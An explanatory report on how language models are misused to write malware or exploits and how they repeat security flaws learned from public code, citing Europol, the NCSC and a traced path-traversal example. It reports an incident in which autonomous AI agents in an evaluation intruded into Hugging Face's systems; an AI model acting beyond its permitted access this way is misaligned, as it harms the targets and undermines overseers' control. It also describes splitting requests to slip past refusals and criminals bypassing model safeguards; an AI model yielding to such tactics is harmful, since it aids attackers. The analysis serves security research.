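# Malicious code from language models and attacks on flaws learned from training data

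## What attackers ask language models for, and where the code comes from

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Computer code is text too, so LLMs can also write software, and most programmers now use them for it. Some people who want to break into computers ask a model for malicious code, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Others want help attacking a known flaw in a widely used program. Models also learned to program partly from flawed public examples, and where they repeat those flaws in other people's software, an attacker may be able to exploit them without asking a model for anything.

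### How a model learns to write code

Developers begin training a language model by collecting an enormous body of text, having the model predict each next fragment, and adjusting it until its predictions improve. The model learns the rules of programming languages, along with programmers' good and bad habits, from examples, without anyone writing the rules down for it.

The code that models learn from comes mainly from public repositories, the websites where programmers store and share their projects, and chiefly from GitHub. Tutorials and forum answers supply more. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) reports that of the 825 gigabytes in The Pile, a well-known training collection, 95 came from GitHub and 32 from Stack Exchange, a family of forums where people answer technical questions. Many commercial models have no such breakdown because their developers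 disclose little about the training data.

*Seed-Coder* (2025) describes in some detail how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built a small code model. The team gathered code files from GitHub, records of the changes programmers had made to their projects, and web pages containing code. Removing duplicates and files with broken syntax cut the raw GitHub data by about 98%. To filter the remaining files for quality, the team had another language model grade some 222,000 sample files, trained a smaller model to reproduce the grades, and threw out roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of all files. The grades covered readability, modularity (sensible division into parts), clarity and reusability. Reusability included freedom from logical errors, so the filter may well have caught some dangerous mistakes. But security itself was not a criterion, so a tidy, well-commented file with a serious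 security flaw could pass.

At the end of this stage the model completes text, but has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that developers fix this with more training of the same sort on different material. They assemble questions followed by good answers, so the model learns to answer questions. They also include harmful questions followed by refusals, so it learns to decline those. The *Seed-Coder* team used about three million pairs of instructions and responses. For harder problems, the team had a model write tests alongside its solution, ran both in a sealed-off environment, and had the model revise until the tests passed or it ran out of attempts.

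Tests like these check whether a program does what its user wants, but they may not check how it handles unexpected input from a stranger, which is where many security flaws show. Ji and colleagues similarly note that HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of 164 programming problems, measures whether code works but not whether it is secure, which may encourage developers to put function first. Later training can teach models to write safer code, for instance by using pairs of flawed and corrected code. But according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey by a large group of universities and companies, such training struggles to overcome patterns already entrenched in the first stage.

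### Malicious code and vulnerable code

Malicious code, or malware, is code that somebody wrote to do harm. For example, a free weather app might show the forecast correctly while sending the phone's saved passwords to a stranger. The app is working as its author intended, so the harm doesn't come from a defect.

People who write vulnerable code usually mean no harm. For example, a sports club's website might let members look up their invoices on pages whose addresses end in the invoice number. If the volunteer who built the site forgot to make it check who is asking, a member who mistypes a digit could see another member's invoice. The site might work for years before anyone notices the flaw. A flaw that lets someone do what the software should not allow is called a vulnerability, and code or a procedure that uses one is called an exploit.

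A model can produce both malware and vulnerable code. It can refuse to write malware because somebody generally has to ask for it, but it writes vulnerable code in response to innocent requests, which it has no reason to refuse.

Specialists keep two public catalogues. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual vulnerabilities in particular products, while CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness. "Fails to check who is asking" is a type of weakness, but if the club's volunteer had used a website package that thousands of other clubs also run, that package's particular flaw might get a CVE number. Researchers rely heavily on CWE. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026) uses it to organize the flaws reported in model-written code into ten groups, including mishandled user input, memory errors and weak cryptography. Ji and colleagues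 note that a weakness on the list can lead to a vulnerability if a malicious person finds and exploits it. Counts based on static analysis, the automatic checking of code for likely flaws without running it, therefore measure suspicious places in the code, some of which may be harmless.

### Three kinds of misuse

The most obvious misuse is to ask a model for malicious code. An attacker may request a complete password stealer, or one component that looks unremarkable by itself. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, call splitting an attack into small, innocent-looking requests "request segmentation", and concede that judging requests one at a time can miss it. Providers try to prevent misuse with trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. These safeguards are weaker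 or absent elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine, where the provider can't monitor its use. Criminals can also use a malicious LLM, meaning a model, or a service built on one, offered to them without the usual safeguards.

A second misuse is to ask for help exploiting a known vulnerability, which the attacker does not need to discover because somebody has already described it publicly. A model might explain the published description, draft an exploit, or carry out part of the attack as an agent, which is a language model set up to use tools and take many steps by itself. By contrast, an attacker who wants a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists when someone first exploits it, must find or buy one.

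The third misuse is to attack flaws that models wrote into other people's software. An honest programmer asks a model for an ordinary feature, gets code that works but has a security flaw, and puts it online. The attacker may never have used a model. Repetition would make this more than the old problem of buggy software. If one model gives the same flawed answer to thousands of programmers, someone who knows its recurring mistakes might know where to look, though whether this works in practice has to be tested. Attackers could plant bad examples in public code for models to learn from, a tactic called data poisoning, but they don't need to, because careless programmers have already published plenty of them.

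An account ban may inconvenience an attacker in the first two cases, but it achieves nothing in the third because the attacker is not a customer.

### Two senses of "unresolved vulnerability"

The phrase "unresolved vulnerability" can mean flawed public code that models learn from and nobody has corrected. It can also mean a published flaw for which a victim has not yet installed the fix, a problem that needs largely different remedies.

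Flawed public code persists largely because programmers copy it. A programmer copies a file from another project, and the copy keeps a vulnerability that the original's maintainers later find and fix. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) uses the established term "orphan vulnerabilities" for these leftover flaws. A training set drawn from many repositories includes the stale copies along with the repaired original, and can include outdated versions of the original too. Forum answers and tutorials cause the same problem, and researchers have been able to trace one example, a path traversal flaw (a mistake that lets a visitor read files outside the folder a website means to share).

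Jahanshahi and Mockus describe a new type of software supply chain, in which a model in effect copies code from its training data, bugs included, but in a way that hides the code's origin. A programmer who copies a file by hand can later check whether the source has changed, but model-written code may have no identifiable source to check. Fixing the original code also doesn't change a model that has already finished training.

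It is uncertain how much of the insecurity in model-written code comes from flaws in the models' training data. Ji and colleagues accept that these flaws contribute, but think the causes are only partly understood, and the secrecy around training data makes them hard to study. They also point to a possible loop in which programmers publish code that models wrote, and developers collect it to train the next models.

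An unpatched system is a more familiar problem. When a software maker announces a flaw and releases a fix, attackers can learn about the flaw as soon as customers do. Installing fixes takes time, so security companies try to block likely attacks in the meantime, as OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes. The flaw usually has a CVE number, and the owner of each machine is responsible for installing the fix. An uncorrected example on a forum may have no CVE number and nobody responsible for it.

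Model-written code sometimes uses outside packages, and Ji and colleagues warn that these may be outdated versions with known, unpatched flaws.

### Why defenders and attackers make the same requests

Much of the code and knowledge that attackers want is dual-use, meaning that it serves both attack and defense. OpenAI, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code and may be about to either fix or exploit them. A defender who has found malware on a company laptop needs to know how it survives a restart, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) points out that defenders ask such questions in the same words as attackers.

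Asking users what they intend is of limited help because attackers can lie. Linder and colleagues therefore propose judging the technical content of a request: how much of an attack the answer would accomplish, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. On their scale, checking a private program for common security flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing exploits for those flaws contributes much more, and finding targets and running the exploits against them amounts to nearly the whole attack.

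In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between security analysis, proofs of concept and exploits, using an old flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, as an example. Security analysis explains where the flaw is. A proof of concept demonstrates it, in this case by making PHP crash under a checking tool. An exploit uses it for an attack, in this case to take control of a server remotely. The researchers treat analysis as safe and exploit writing as risky, but proofs of concept vary. Some show only that a bug exists, while others need only a trivial edit to become a working attack. Three security experts therefore rated each proof of concept on a four-step scale according to how much work would remain for an attacker. A severity rating for the vulnerability would not measure this, because a proof of concept for a very severe flaw can give an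 attacker almost no help.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from high-risk activities with legitimate defensive uses. It blocks both by default on some of its models, but security professionals can apply for access to the high-risk category. Any user can have Anthropic's generally available models review code or patch known issues, but malware analysis may be blocked. OpenAI also makes access depend on identity. In its example, the standard model declines a request for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, while the same model with trusted access complies with an identically worded request from a verified defender.

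In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into these restrictions while investigating an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff tried to have commercial models analyze the record of the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked the material, which was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. According to Saebo and colleagues, the intruder was a set of OpenAI's internal agents in the middle of a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face did not conclude that safeguards on commercial models are a mistake. But the episode shows that requests containing attack commands can come from defenders, so it would be wrong to count every refusal as a crime prevented or every answer as help to a criminal.

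### What each kind of evidence can answer

A criminal's use of a model does not show that the model made much difference. This difference, called uplift, is how much better or faster a person does a harmful task with a model than with other available tools, such as search engines and ready-made malware. Uplift is hard to observe outside a laboratory, and most of the evidence about it is indirect.

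The early evidence included expert judgment, such as a 2023 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Later evidence includes experiments, captured malware and telemetry, the records that a provider or security company collects from the systems it runs or protects. These sources support different conclusions. Researchers can show in a laboratory that a model is able to write working malware, even if no one has used it that way. A provider may log a criminal's request without learning whether an attack followed.

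| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Expert assessments | What did informed people expect, and on what grounds? |
| Tracing of a flawed public example | Can a mistake pass from public code into what models write? |
| Laboratory tests with ordinary programming tasks | How often do models write vulnerable code under stated conditions? |
| Studies of recurring flaws | Could an attacker predict where model-written software is weak? |
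| Laboratory tests with harmful requests | Which requests do models fulfill, and does the resulting code work? |
| Provider records, recovered prompts and criminal forums | What have criminals tried to do with models, as far as anyone noticed? |
| Malware samples | Did a model probably write this code, or does the malware call on one while it runs? |
| Investigated attacks and court cases | What did a model contribute to a real attack, and what damage followed? |
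| Tests of countermeasures | Does a measure reduce flaws or misuse, and what does it cost legitimate users? |

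## What police and security agencies concluded from expert judgement

On March 27, 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Europol published an assessment of what criminals could do with it, *ChatGPT* (2023). Europol's Innovation Lab chose ChatGPT because it was the best-known and most widely used language model at the time. The lab held workshops with Europol specialists in cybercrime, organized crime, counterterrorism, operational analysis and information technology. The specialists tried out criminal uses, and some police uses, on the chatbot, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

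The specialists found a wide range of criminal uses, including phishing messages (which trick people into handing over passwords or money), fake investment offers, propaganda and malicious code. In the same month as the assessment, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and described it as less likely to respond to requests for forbidden content. Europol repeated the checks on GPT-4 and found that all of the criminal uses still worked and that some of the harmful answers were more advanced than before.

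### Code for people who cannot program

Europol reported that ChatGPT could already create basic tools for malicious purposes, such as phishing pages, which imitate a real website, and malicious scripts in VBA, the language for automating Microsoft Office documents. These tools were not new or sophisticated, but Europol thought they mattered because someone with no technical knowledge could now use them against a victim's computer. ChatGPT's safeguards offered weak protection because they worked only when the model identified what the code was for.

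Europol expected GPT-4 to be more useful to criminals because it was better at following the context of a program and correcting mistakes. Europol called this an invaluable resource for a would-be criminal with little technical knowledge, and said more advanced users might use it to refine or even automate their methods.

It is less clear how much a novice gained in 2023. In the same document, Europol warned that ChatGPT's answers sounded plausible but were often wrong. A professional programmer has a fair chance of noticing errors in code, whereas someone who can't program may notice only that nothing happens. GPT-4's skill at fixing errors would have helped, and later models are much better at it. But Europol did not report testing whether a novice could build and use one of these tools from start to finish.

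Europol also wrote that malicious actors had quickly used ChatGPT to create malware. Its example was a December 2022 blog post by Check Point Research, part of a security company, which had used ChatGPT to create a complete infection chain, from a targeted phishing email to remote control of the victim's machine. This demonstration by defenders is good evidence that the model could help with such an attack, but no evidence that a criminal had carried one out.

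### What the workshops left unmeasured

Europol wanted to raise awareness among police, and a collection of examples is enough for that because a single success proves that something is possible. Criminal investigators are also well placed to judge whether an answer would help a criminal, which a computer scientist might get wrong. The workshops are much weaker evidence of how often models helped, or how much.

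The public text does not report how many uses the specialists tried, how many attempts each use took, or how many refusals they met. If the workshops kept only the ideas that worked, the failures went unreported.

The missing counts also make the GPT-4 check hard to interpret. Europol's result and OpenAI's statement that the new model was less likely to give forbidden answers could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose the older model gives a forbidden answer on half of all attempts at some task, and the newer one on a tenth. A patient user would still get an answer from the newer model, after ten tries on average instead of two. A tester who checks only whether the task can still be done would report no improvement. But the extra tries could matter a lot to a provider that bans accounts after repeated suspicious requests.

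It is also unclear what "worked" means for code. A phishing email only has to be convincing, which a specialist can judge by reading it, but a malicious program has to run, do what its author wants, and get past any security software the victim has. Europol does not state which of these the specialists checked.

The specialists also did not report comparing ChatGPT with other tools. Europol accepted that everything ChatGPT provided was freely available on the internet, but it was concerned because a user could ask follow-up questions and get specific steps without having to search through many pages and summarize them. The specialists could have tested this plausible claim about uplift by giving the same harmless stand-in task to two groups of novices, one with ChatGPT and one with only a search engine, and comparing how many finished and how long they took.

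Some of the missing detail may be in a longer version of the assessment, which Europol restricted to law enforcement. Europol had good reason to do this, since a full record of the successful requests would have been a manual for criminals. But outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests or see how demanding they were.

### Europol's forecasts three years later

Europol predicted in 2023 that models would get better at everything they could already do. It said that skilled criminals might use them to automate sophisticated operations. It also said that criminals might host malicious LLMs, which it called "dark LLMs", on the dark web (the part of the internet that people reach through anonymizing software), and that these models could become a key criminal business model.

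Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the latest edition of its yearly Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment, allows a partial check. Its basis is firmer than the workshops' because it draws mainly on intelligence from major investigations that Europol supported in 2025. The rest came from the agency's cybercrime specialists and outside reports. Europol still describes the material as primarily qualitative.

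Europol's 2026 assessment has AI in its subtitle, but its passage on automation and AI is three paragraphs long and contains no figures. Europol does not report how many investigations involved suspects who used a language model, or how many malware samples a model helped to write. It does give figures on other subjects, such as the more than 120 active ransomware brands it observed in 2025 and the 40,000 SIM cards that one fraud service ran. Further remarks on AI are scattered through the chapters on fraud and ransomware.

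Models improved, as predicted, but Europol's 2026 assessment contains little about how this affected malware. Europol lists "AI-powered code-assembly tools" among the things that help ransomware operators change direction quickly, along with leaked ransomware code and ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers let other criminals use their software and infrastructure for a share of the ransom. It does not try to separate the effect of AI from that of the other two.

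The other two are strong competition. According to Europol, a long-running service called Phobos let customers with little technical expertise tailor ransomware campaigns. DragonForce, a group active since 2023, offers ransomware assembled from the leaked code of two other gangs. The newest version of LockBit, once a leading brand, costs a little over €400. The 2023 workshops lacked this kind of baseline. If a beginner can get working ransomware that cheaply, often with the payment system and the website for leaking stolen data included, a model that writes another ransomware program adds less than it might seem to. It could add more for a criminal who wants something the market doesn't sell.

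The prediction about dark LLMs has partly come true. Europol now calls the dark web an important hub for malicious LLMs and says criminals can tailor a model by giving it malware samples or guides to fraud. The only source it cites for this is an article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In its chapter on fraud, Europol cites industry intelligence that criminals frequently rely on public models whose safeguards they have bypassed. This suggests that many criminals manage without malicious LLMs. Europol gives no sales or customer numbers to show whether malicious LLMs are a key business model. Forum posts and seller records are better evidence on that question.

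Europol is unclear about how far criminals have automated their work with AI. It calls agentic AI a "developing driver for crime" in its fraud chapter, but says in its closing outlook that criminals have already begun using agents that can run entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement. The two passages could both be true if a few criminals have started and most have not, but Europol gives no case or number to support the stronger claim. Automation also doesn't have to involve a language model. Europol notes that Qilin, a dominant ransomware group in 2025, seems to be automating attacks on vulnerabilities in a common brand of remote-access device, and does not mention AI there.

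### How the NCSC words its forecasts

Words like "may" and "could" make the 2023 forecasts almost impossible to get wrong. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, takes more of a risk. Its assessors use a fixed set of terms, each of which stands for a range of probabilities on a scale for British intelligence assessments. "Realistic possibility", for instance, is a weaker term than "likely". The NCSC applied this scale in NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which it published in May 2025 as a successor to an assessment from January 2024. The judgments that bear most on malicious code and vulnerabilities are these:

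| NCSC's wording in May 2025 | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | Attackers already use AI to study victims, research vulnerabilities, develop exploits and write basic malware |
| Almost certain | By 2027, AI tools will make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, so unpatched systems will face more attacks |
| Highly likely | AI will increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, rather than by creating new kinds of attack |
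| Highly likely | Skilled criminals will work on getting around safeguards so that they can sell AI tools as a service |
| Realistic possibility | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defenses lag or stay as they are |
| Unlikely | Anyone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Remote chance | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defense by 2027 |

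Known vulnerabilities get special attention because attackers may exploit them before owners install a fix. The NCSC reported that the time between announcement and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. This forecast only requires models to speed up work that skilled people already do. The NCSC was particularly worried about poorly secured industrial equipment in critical infrastructure and its suppliers.

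The NCSC also ranks the beneficiaries differently from Europol's 2023 assessment, which focused on people without technical knowledge. It expected only highly capable states, with money, expertise and good training data, to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term. Most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models. Novices would improve "from a low base", mainly at opportunistic information gathering and disruption. The NCSC does not publish the evidence behind this ranking, some of which is classified. But the ranking is consistent with the cheap ransomware described in Europol's later assessment, because the simplest help is least useful where ready-made tools are already on sale.

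Graded wording makes it possible, in principle, to score a forecaster's accuracy. Over many forecasts, events that the NCSC calls "highly likely" should happen about as often as that term implies. A single event, such as the intrusion by autonomous agents at Hugging Face in July 2026, is weaker evidence. That intrusion does not settle whether the NCSC was wrong to judge fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, because unlikely events sometimes happen, the agents were taking part in an evaluation rather than working for a criminal, and the NCSC did not define how sophisticated an attack must be to count as advanced.

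### The warnings of 2026

In June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defense, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Their forecast is blunter than anything in the NCSC's assessment of the year before, and they gave no probability.

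In November the NCSC extended its forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and in its Annual Review. In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency rates it highly likely that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, and unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. It also considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). On December 1 the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

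Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, summarized the same Annual Review's figures on recent attacks. In the year to the end of August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks. It gave support in 337 of these cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on familiar methods, namely known flaws in internet-connected systems, stolen login details, and deception. Among large organizations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote-access service.

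These figures record how attackers got in, so they can't show how much AI has mattered so far. An attacker who had a model draft the exploit for a known flaw would fall into the same category as one who wrote it by hand. The figures are consistent with the NCSC's 2025 prediction that AI would improve existing techniques rather than create new ones, but they would look the same if attackers had not used AI at all. To distinguish the two possibilities, investigators would have to record whether a model helped, and they can often only guess.

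A change in the number of incidents would be more informative. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in November that there could be an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. Martin reported that Horne was concerned that people can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a once unimaginable scale. Horne did not attribute the danger to new kinds of attack. He noted that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

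Martin said experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Attackers might be slower than software makers to adopt the new tools, in which case the rise is still to come. Defenders may also be gaining more from AI, since attackers can no longer use a flaw as a zero-day if the maker finds and fixes it first. That benefit depends on owners installing the fix, though, and the NCSC noted that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have a patch.

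The NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they control the systems and can monitor and change them. But Martin also quotes its warning that this advantage depends on investment and discipline.

### Disagreements and how much they matter

The Five Eyes statement refers to months, while the forecasts from the NCSC, one of the Five Eyes agencies, run to 2028. Both timescales can be right, because the statement is about what models will be able to do and the Annual Review forecasts what attackers will have done with them. Criminals may take a good while to adopt a capability, especially if their old methods still work.

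The agencies appear to disagree more seriously about automation. In May 2025 the NCSC thought that skilled people would have to stay involved in advanced attacks until at least 2027. In 2026 Europol said that criminals had already begun using agents able to run whole criminal operations. This may be partly because the agencies had different operations in mind, since running a scam from first message to payment is much easier to automate than breaking into a well-defended power company. Agents also improved a great deal in the year between the two documents. Europol gave no example, so it is hard to know whether the agencies really disagree.

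Agreement between the agencies is weaker evidence because they aren't fully independent. The NCSC contributed to the Five Eyes statement, and both it and Europol draw on information from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they describe. Agencies also have their own reasons to warn early. An attack that nobody foresaw would embarrass the NCSC far more than a warning that came to nothing, and its job is to persuade busy organizations to install their updates. The warnings may still be right, but these incentives are a reason to give more weight to specific, graded forecasts than to phrases like "step change".

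Even a specific forecast can be hard to check. If a ransomware gang attacks a British hospital in 2027, someone will have to decide whether its malware was "AI-powered". The phrase could cover a program that calls on a model while it runs, or one that a programmer wrote with ordinary AI assistance. Such assistance may leave no trace in the finished code, so if it counts, the forecast could come true without anyone being able to confirm it.

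Forecasts about known vulnerabilities are easier to test, because the flaws are public and security companies record attacks on them. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports the NCSC's view that attackers will likely use AI to exploit such flaws in outdated technology at scale by 2028. The May 2025 judgment was more confident, using "almost certainly" instead of "likely," but it made the weaker claim that AI would make attackers more capable and attacks on unpatched systems more numerous. The newer forecast is specifically about large-scale use against old equipment.

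These agencies say much less about vulnerable code that models write for honest programmers. Europol's public text from 2023 makes no claim about vulnerabilities in training data, though it mentions that most of ChatGPT's data dated from before late 2021 and that answers based on it might be biased. It also warns that someone might train a model on harmful material. The NCSC's 2025 assessment warns that attackers will target AI systems and that developers may rush out insecure ones, but it does not discuss flaws that models pick up from public code and repeat. That idea comes from software security researchers, who have an advantage here because much of the flawed code is public and they can trace it without classified intelligence or police files.

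## How one flawed code example passed into language models

The flawed example that researchers have traced most fully is a short JavaScript file server posted on GitHub in 2010. It lets visitors to a website fetch the files in one folder, such as pages and images. A team based mainly at Leiden University in the Netherlands followed it through forum answers, programming courses and more than a thousand software projects. When the team asked chatbots to write a file server, most of the answers had the same flaw (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025, *Eradicating the Unseen*).

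### The flaw and why it survived

The program has a path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor read any file that the program can open, including files outside the shared folder. The program adds the file location that the visitor requests to the location of the shared folder and sends back whatever it finds there. A requested location can include instructions to go up to the folder that contains the current one, and the program follows them without checking whether the result is still inside the shared folder. Some versions also load a whole file into memory before sending it, so a request for an enormous file can crash the server.

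Trying the attack in a web browser is the obvious test, but it doesn't reveal the flaw. Browsers and the command-line tool curl normally remove the instructions to go up a level from an address before sending it. A programmer who sees the attack fail may conclude that the program is safe, but an attacker can use software that sends the address unaltered.

Akhoundali and colleagues think this explains the discussion under the original post. In 2012 a programmer commented that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but someone who had tested the program replied that it was safe. When a third warning appeared in 2018, someone replied that its author had not understood the issue.

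By then the program had spread. A version appeared in documentation by Mozilla's developer community in 2015, and nobody fixed it until 2022. In late 2015 the program also appeared on Stack Overflow, a well-known programming forum, on a page with more than 758,000 views. On another Stack Overflow page, a programmer suspected the flaw in 2016 but could not confirm it, so readers kept assuming the code was safe. Several programming courses also taught the program.

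### Counting the copies

To find copies, the team searched GitHub for files containing several of the program's distinctive terms and found 41,870 files from 40,546 projects. Static analysis marked 8,397 of these files as vulnerable. Because static analysis can be wrong, the team then tried to run each suspect program in an isolated environment and fetch a marker file from outside the shared folder. This worked for 1,756 projects, and the team could also crash 484 of the programs.

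The true number is probably higher. GitHub limits how many search results it returns, and 3,908 of the suspect files would not run automatically. The team ran the 30 most popular of these by hand and found that nine were vulnerable.

The danger posed by the 1,756 projects is harder to judge. The team's automatic scoring gave the median project 9.1 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, which counts as critical. But some maintainers replied that they used the server only for development or testing. The team points out that an attacker on the same network might still reach such a server. Of the 464 projects whose maintainers received full details, 63 fixed the flaw.

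### What the chatbots wrote

The team tested eight chatbots or chatbot modes, including GPT-3.5 and three modes of Microsoft's Copilot. In one scenario, it asked for a file server without mentioning security, then asked the chatbot to make the result secure. In the other, it asked for a secure file server from the start. It ran each scenario ten times per chatbot and tried to attack every program it got back.

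| Request | Vulnerable answers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| A file server, with no mention of security | 76 (95%) |
| A follow-up request to secure that code | 42 (52.5%) |
| A secure file server from the start | 56 (70%) |

These figures count flaws that the team could exploit, so they are more reliable than counts from static analysis. But GPT-3.5 and Copilot's balanced mode produced no secure programs under any condition, so some of the other chatbots must have done considerably better than the totals suggest.

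The wording of the request also matters, because the team told the chatbots not to use third-party libraries (ready-made packages by other programmers). A professional would often use such a package, and a good package would already contain the missing check. Without one, a chatbot has to write the server by hand, as the old tutorials did. The 95% figure applies to one task, which the team chose because it knew about the flaw. Measuring the rate for ordinary programming tasks would take a broader set of tests.

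Asking for security afterward worked better than asking at the start, which is a little surprising. Perhaps it is easier for a model to find a flaw in code already in the conversation than to avoid it while writing. One of the eight, Copilot's creative mode, showed the opposite pattern.

### Path traversal in newer tests

GPT-3.5 is a very old model as of late 2026. No published study seems to have repeated the file-server test on current models, which may well have learned to avoid this particular mistake. But several recent studies show that models still produce path traversal flaws in other programs.

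In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), researchers asked different chatbots for the same small part of a Python website. Google's Gemini wrote code open to path traversal, while IBM's watsonx used a ready-made function that keeps visitors inside the intended folder. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) lists path traversal among the most frequent weaknesses in model-written Python and also reports many cases in Go, another programming language. The researchers suggest that the Go cases may arise because typical public examples do little to check file locations, but they did not test this.

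*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found the same type of flaw in scripts that models wrote to automate repetitive tasks for people who don't program. These users are unlikely to notice a missing check. In the review by Basic and Giaretta, 10 of the 21 studies of model-written code list path traversal. The reviewers decline to compare rates between studies because the tasks and methods differ too much, so their table can't show whether the problem is becoming less common.

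### Why the number of bad examples matters

A model can repeat a flaw without copying a file. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) summarizes research on memorization, which found that models rarely reproduce training code word for word. But training makes common patterns more probable, so the mix of safe and unsafe examples matters.

Suppose a model was trained on 100 file servers, 90 unsafe and 10 safe, and learned these proportions exactly. If it produces each pattern as often as it appeared in training, 90% of its file servers will be unsafe. If it always produces the more common pattern, all of them will be unsafe.

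Many models have a setting called temperature that controls how strongly they favor likely choices. In the toy example, the chance of an unsafe answer at temperature T is

0.9^(1/T) ÷ (0.9^(1/T) + 0.1^(1/T)).

This gives the original 90% at a temperature of 1, about 99% at 0.5, and 75% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance approaches 100%. Real models generate text one small fragment at a time, which makes the calculation more complicated, but low temperatures still favor whatever was already most likely.

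The same arithmetic makes gradual repair look discouraging. If programmers fixed 30 of the 90 unsafe examples before the next model was trained, a model that samples in proportion would still write an unsafe server 60% of the time. A model that always picks the most likely pattern would write one every time until safe examples became the majority.

A request for a secure server should also make the model favor patterns from public examples that discuss security, which are presumably safer than average. This fits the Leiden test, where the number of vulnerable answers fell from 76 to 56. The number may have stayed high because several people had publicly declared the flawed program safe.

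It is unknown what share of the file servers in the training data are vulnerable. Akhoundali and colleagues counted vulnerable projects but not safe file servers, so their 1,756 projects could be most of the relevant examples or a small part of them. Stack Overflow views can't be used to estimate the share, because a page with 758,000 views may appear only once in the training data. Model developers also remove duplicates, which would eliminate exact copies of the program, though versions with different names and layout might survive.

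### Does the match prove the cause?

The Leiden team showed that a flaw was common in public code and that chatbots wrote the same flaw. The team did not retrain a model without the flawed examples to see whether it still wrote the flaw, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model. The researchers write that popular models "seem to have been poisoned", but they don't know whether GitHub projects or teaching materials had more influence.

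The models and the programmers may instead have made the same mistake independently. The simplest way to write a file server is to append the requested path to the folder's path, and the result works in ordinary use. A model that had seen only safe file servers might still omit the check that the requested file is inside the folder, much as a beginner would. So even a perfect match between public code and model output would leave some doubt about whether the models learned the flaw from that code.

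Jahanshahi and Mockus searched The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, for files that had a newer version fixing a known vulnerability. Even the cleaned version of the collection contained 19,944 such files, or about one in 4,400, relating to 6,947 CVEs. Half of the updates to files in the collection dated from June 2020 or earlier, so many of the fixes were probably available well before the collection came out in 2024.

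This confirms that models can be exposed to code with known flaws, but Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that they did not test the effect on what models write. Their count also depends on programmers mentioning a CVE when they fixed the code. It would miss most copies of the file server, because the Leiden team obtained CVEs for only two prominent projects.

### Experiments that changed the training data

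The most informative experiments train the same model on different data and compare the results. Improta and colleagues ran the largest, using a small version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open-weight Chinese model. They collected 4.4 million Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) from an earlier version of The Stack. The static analysis tool Semgrep flagged about 5% of them for security, maintainability or other quality problems.

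The researchers further trained one copy of the model on the whole set. They trained a second copy on the same set without the flagged functions or those with broken syntax. They had each copy write the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first copy and 2.16% from the second. The second copy was about as good at programming, solving 50% of the problems on a standard test compared with 51% for the first.

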